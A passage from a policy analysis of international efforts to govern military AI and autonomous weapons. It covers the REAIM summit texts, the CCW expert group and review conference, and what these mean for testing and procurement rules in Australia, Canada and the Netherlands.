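| A national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer | Whether a named official holds the post | Whether that official can stop a project |
| Risk assessments | Whether anyone considered one | Whether anyone acted on the risks |

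The text assigns no one to check compliance and doesn't require states to report their progress. It encourages them to share information about policies, oversight and methods of legal review voluntarily, where national security allows. A national audit office could still use the recommendations as a checklist. The 45 states could also publicly answer a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they keep a register of tested uses, without revealing to an enemy how well their weapons perform.

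### The American declaration

The United States launched its own text in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Its non-binding commitments include testing systems within well-defined uses, training operators and reviewing weapons for legality. Many states endorsed both the declaration and the REAIM texts.

The declaration's status is now uncertain. In December 2025 the Dutch government still listed it among the initiatives its defence ministry had joined, and described it as a way to exchange knowledge and explore cooperation. It is hard to find any public announcement of an American withdrawal. However, Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, refer to capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggest that REAIM could take over some of it. The commitments therefore seem to stand, but much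 of the activity around them may have stopped. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy emphasizes speed, which gives American officials little reason to revive that activity.

A small ministry that had counted on American experts to explain how to test a system will now have to ask another country, and the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain are obvious candidates.

### A Dutch commission and two UN resolutions

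The Dutch foreign minister launched the Global Commission on REAIM in 2023, with independent members from several countries. Its report, *Responsible by Design*, appeared on 23 September 2025, and Prime Minister Dick Schoof presented it to the UN General Assembly. According to RSIS, the report makes five core recommendations, and the A Coruña text took up two of them. These were to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life.

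RSIS finds no trace in the text of the other three: a binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. It considers the omissions unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals and new international bodies cost money. The final text does partly reflect the proposal for an expert network, since it supports regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts. This is looser than what the defence minister of the Netherlands, a co-host, wanted. His summit speech, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (Brekelmans, 2026), called for a strong network of expertise that would build on the Commission's work.

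HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) describes the text's reference to the report as a direct contribution to international policy. That is fair up to a point, but states only "take note" of the report and its recommendations, a diplomatic phrase that does not commit them to following any of the recommendations.

The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly. Their first resolution, in 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. His report appeared in June 2025. A second resolution that year called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Both passed by large majorities, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states.

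Dutch officials expected to help UN staff shape the agenda for the Geneva talks, which the UN scheduled for June 2026. RSIS hoped the meeting would revive some of the momentum lost before A Coruña. A published outcome is hard to find, perhaps only because the talks were informal and didn't need one. The resolutions gave states that had never attended a REAIM summit a chance to comment, and they kept the subject on the UN's agenda in a year when American interest was falling.

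### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Netherlands had its most demanding role in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia and China, and regulates each type of weapon through a separate protocol. Its members established a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, and Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired it from 2024 to 2026.

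A 2023 mandate (reproduced in United Nations, 2025) required the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group had to draft the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be binding. It also had to work by consensus, so any member could block the result. In den Bosch wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it over two and a half years, with 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

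The agreed elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by an operator. They exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the time. The description therefore does not cover a reconnaissance drone that marks vehicles for an analyst, or software that ranks targets for a commander to choose from. Most of the AI that Canada, Australia and the Netherlands are buying falls into these two categories, so even a binding protocol based on this description would not regulate it.

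For weapons that fall within it, the elements call for a responsible human chain of command; limits on target types, duration, area and scale; and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. They also call for measures against biased data and automation bias, and make clear that responsibility can't be transferred to a machine.

Much of what negotiators gave up to reach consensus concerned testing. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* includes an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. At that meeting, Brazil's delegate regretted that the final text had lost references to reliability, predictability and traceability that were in all earlier drafts. Austria's delegate complained of important deletions and of last-minute changes by a few delegations. France's delegate listed several subjects that still needed work,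 including the technical characteristics of tests and the legal review of modified systems. The American delegate also wanted more time to discuss when and how states should review modifications.

Of the texts produced by the two Dutch-led routes, the REAIM text kept its language on testing but lost the support of the United States and China. The Geneva text had the support of all the major powers but lost much of the vocabulary that testers need.

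### The November review conference

Members of the convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the conference ended in the early hours of 21 November after hours of night-time talks. The conference endorsed the elements and told the experts to turn them into an instrument, again without prejudging its nature, and to report in 2028. The experts must also recommend whether members should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

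The conference's decision falls between two proposals described in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029, arguing that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. The conference allowed ten days a year and avoided the word "negotiate".

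Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both judgements are reasonable. The experts may now draft an agreement rather than only list its parts, but JURIST reports that opposition from major powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented formal treaty negotiations. Those powers can also block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028.

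The convention has produced strong rules before. Its 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. But a laser meant to blind people is easier to define than unreliable software, and a protocol binds only the states that join it.

### Where the three countries stood on a binding treaty

The Netherlands has the clearest position of the three. Its 2023 defence AI strategy supports an international ban on autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, and regulation of the others. The December 2025 letter adds that the government considers it important for states that develop or use such weapons to take part. These statements suggest that the Dutch favour firm limits but would be reluctant to adopt them in a treaty without the main military powers. As chair, In den Bosch also had to find wording that everyone could accept, which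 left him little room to campaign for a binding text.

Canada praised the process more clearly than it committed to a result. Global Affairs Canada (2025) said it was encouraged by the progress and thanked the Dutch for their leadership, and a working paper by Canada (2025) called the experts' work productive. It is hard to find an explicit commitment to a binding treaty in 2026 from either Canada or Australia.

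In 2023, Australia and Canada joined the United States, Britain, Japan, Poland and South Korea in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons based on existing humanitarian law. Their position was then closer to the American preference for clarifying existing rules than to the call for a new protocol that seven states now make. Either government may have changed its position since.

Votes and counts from 2026 narrow the possibilities only slightly. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. None of the three middle powers voted against the resolution; the five that did were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The resolution left the legal form open enough that a state could vote for it without promising to join a treaty. *98 States support a legally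 binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 supporters during the review conference, but JURIST describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, a broader group. None of the three middle powers was among the seven states that proposed the fastest route to a protocol.

### Traces in national rules

Australia's March 2026 policy is the best evidence that these texts have reached a national rule, because it expressly implements the first two REAIM texts and the Political Declaration. It is harder to show that the texts changed the policy's content. The policy requires reliable performance in "well-defined use cases", but the Pentagon's 2020 principles had already called for "explicit, well-defined uses", and NATO's 2021 principles and the Political Declaration contain very similar wording. If Australia borrowed the phrase,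 it probably came from the United States, and the summits at most helped to spread it.

The A Coruña text calls for clear responsibility throughout a system's life but has nothing like Australia's handover procedure for Accountable Officers. HCSS describes a workshop at A Coruña on how accountability passes from one party to another. Australia now has a working rule on this, which could in turn influence international discussions.

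Dutch diplomacy has had less visible effect at home. In March 2025 the Netherlands presented a blueprint at a UN conference to help defence organisations put responsible AI policies into practice, and by December its defence ministry was examining how to apply the Global Commission's recommendations. Five months later, the ministry was still investigating how to verify and validate military AI. It may be turning the Commission's advice into internal instructions, but no published Dutch test requirement comes from that advice.

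Canada's AI strategy dates from 2024, before the A Coruña text. The risk framework and operating practices planned in the strategy would be the natural place for a rule on tested uses or familiarisation training. If Canadian officials publish those documents, readers could compare them with the A Coruña text.

### Empty promises or common expectations among buyers

Critics can argue that a declaration the largest powers don't sign restrains neither the middle powers' main supplier nor their likely opponents. The United States builds many of the systems that middle powers buy, and Russia and China build many of those they might face. Singapore's delegate made a similar point in Geneva, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons didn't join.

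Brekelmans told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". In that problem, each side does better by dropping its restrictions whatever the other side does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept them. This fits a limit such as requiring a person to approve every shot, which could make a force slower than an enemy without that rule. It fits testing much less well, because an army that skips its snow trials to save time may field drones that miss 12% of the vehicles below them, which hurts the army even if its enemy tests nothing. Middle powers therefore have their own reasons to require tests, with or without a promise from Beijing.

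The best reply to the critics is that a Dutch tender binds an American company that wants the contract, whether or not the US government endorsed anything at A Coruña. If many buyers ask for the same evidence, the company has a reason to produce it routinely.

In the earlier invented example, 299 snow trials cost C$29,900 per drone for an army that buys 20. If the states that endorsed the A Coruña text ordered 1,000 drones between them and all required snow results, the same trials would cost C$598 per drone. Even if the US Army bought 2,000, these states would account for a third of sales, so the company would be much less likely to refuse.

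So far, the buyers have agreed only that testing should be robust and proportionate. One could ask for 299 trials in snow, another for 60 in rain, and a third for a certificate from the manufacturer. The manufacturer could then reasonably treat each request as a special order. Public tenders that quote the A Coruña text are also hard to find.

Some of the preparatory work has been done. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, released a report at the summit with figures on which kinds of assurance matter most when buying different types of military AI. It also launched voluntary guidelines for companies with the UN human rights office, developed with participants from Microsoft, Hitachi America and a Japanese defence technology foundation. The guidelines are also meant to help governments buy responsibly.

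Horowitz and Kahn think middle powers should keep REAIM going and worry less about how far the United States and China take part. They point out that armed forces want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that diplomatic talks about restrictions can become disconnected from what forces are already fielding. RSIS similarly suggests that a fourth summit may need to do more than produce another general text and work on putting safeguards into practice. No host for a fourth summit had come forward when the third ended.

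A common tender clause would be a good subject for that meeting. It could require suppliers to break down their test results by weather and terrain, and let each country set its own limit. A dozen willing buyers could start using it without waiting for 128 states to agree. The clause would not restrain Russian drones, but it would let a Canadian officer check the supplier's file to see whether Canada's own drones had been tested in snow.
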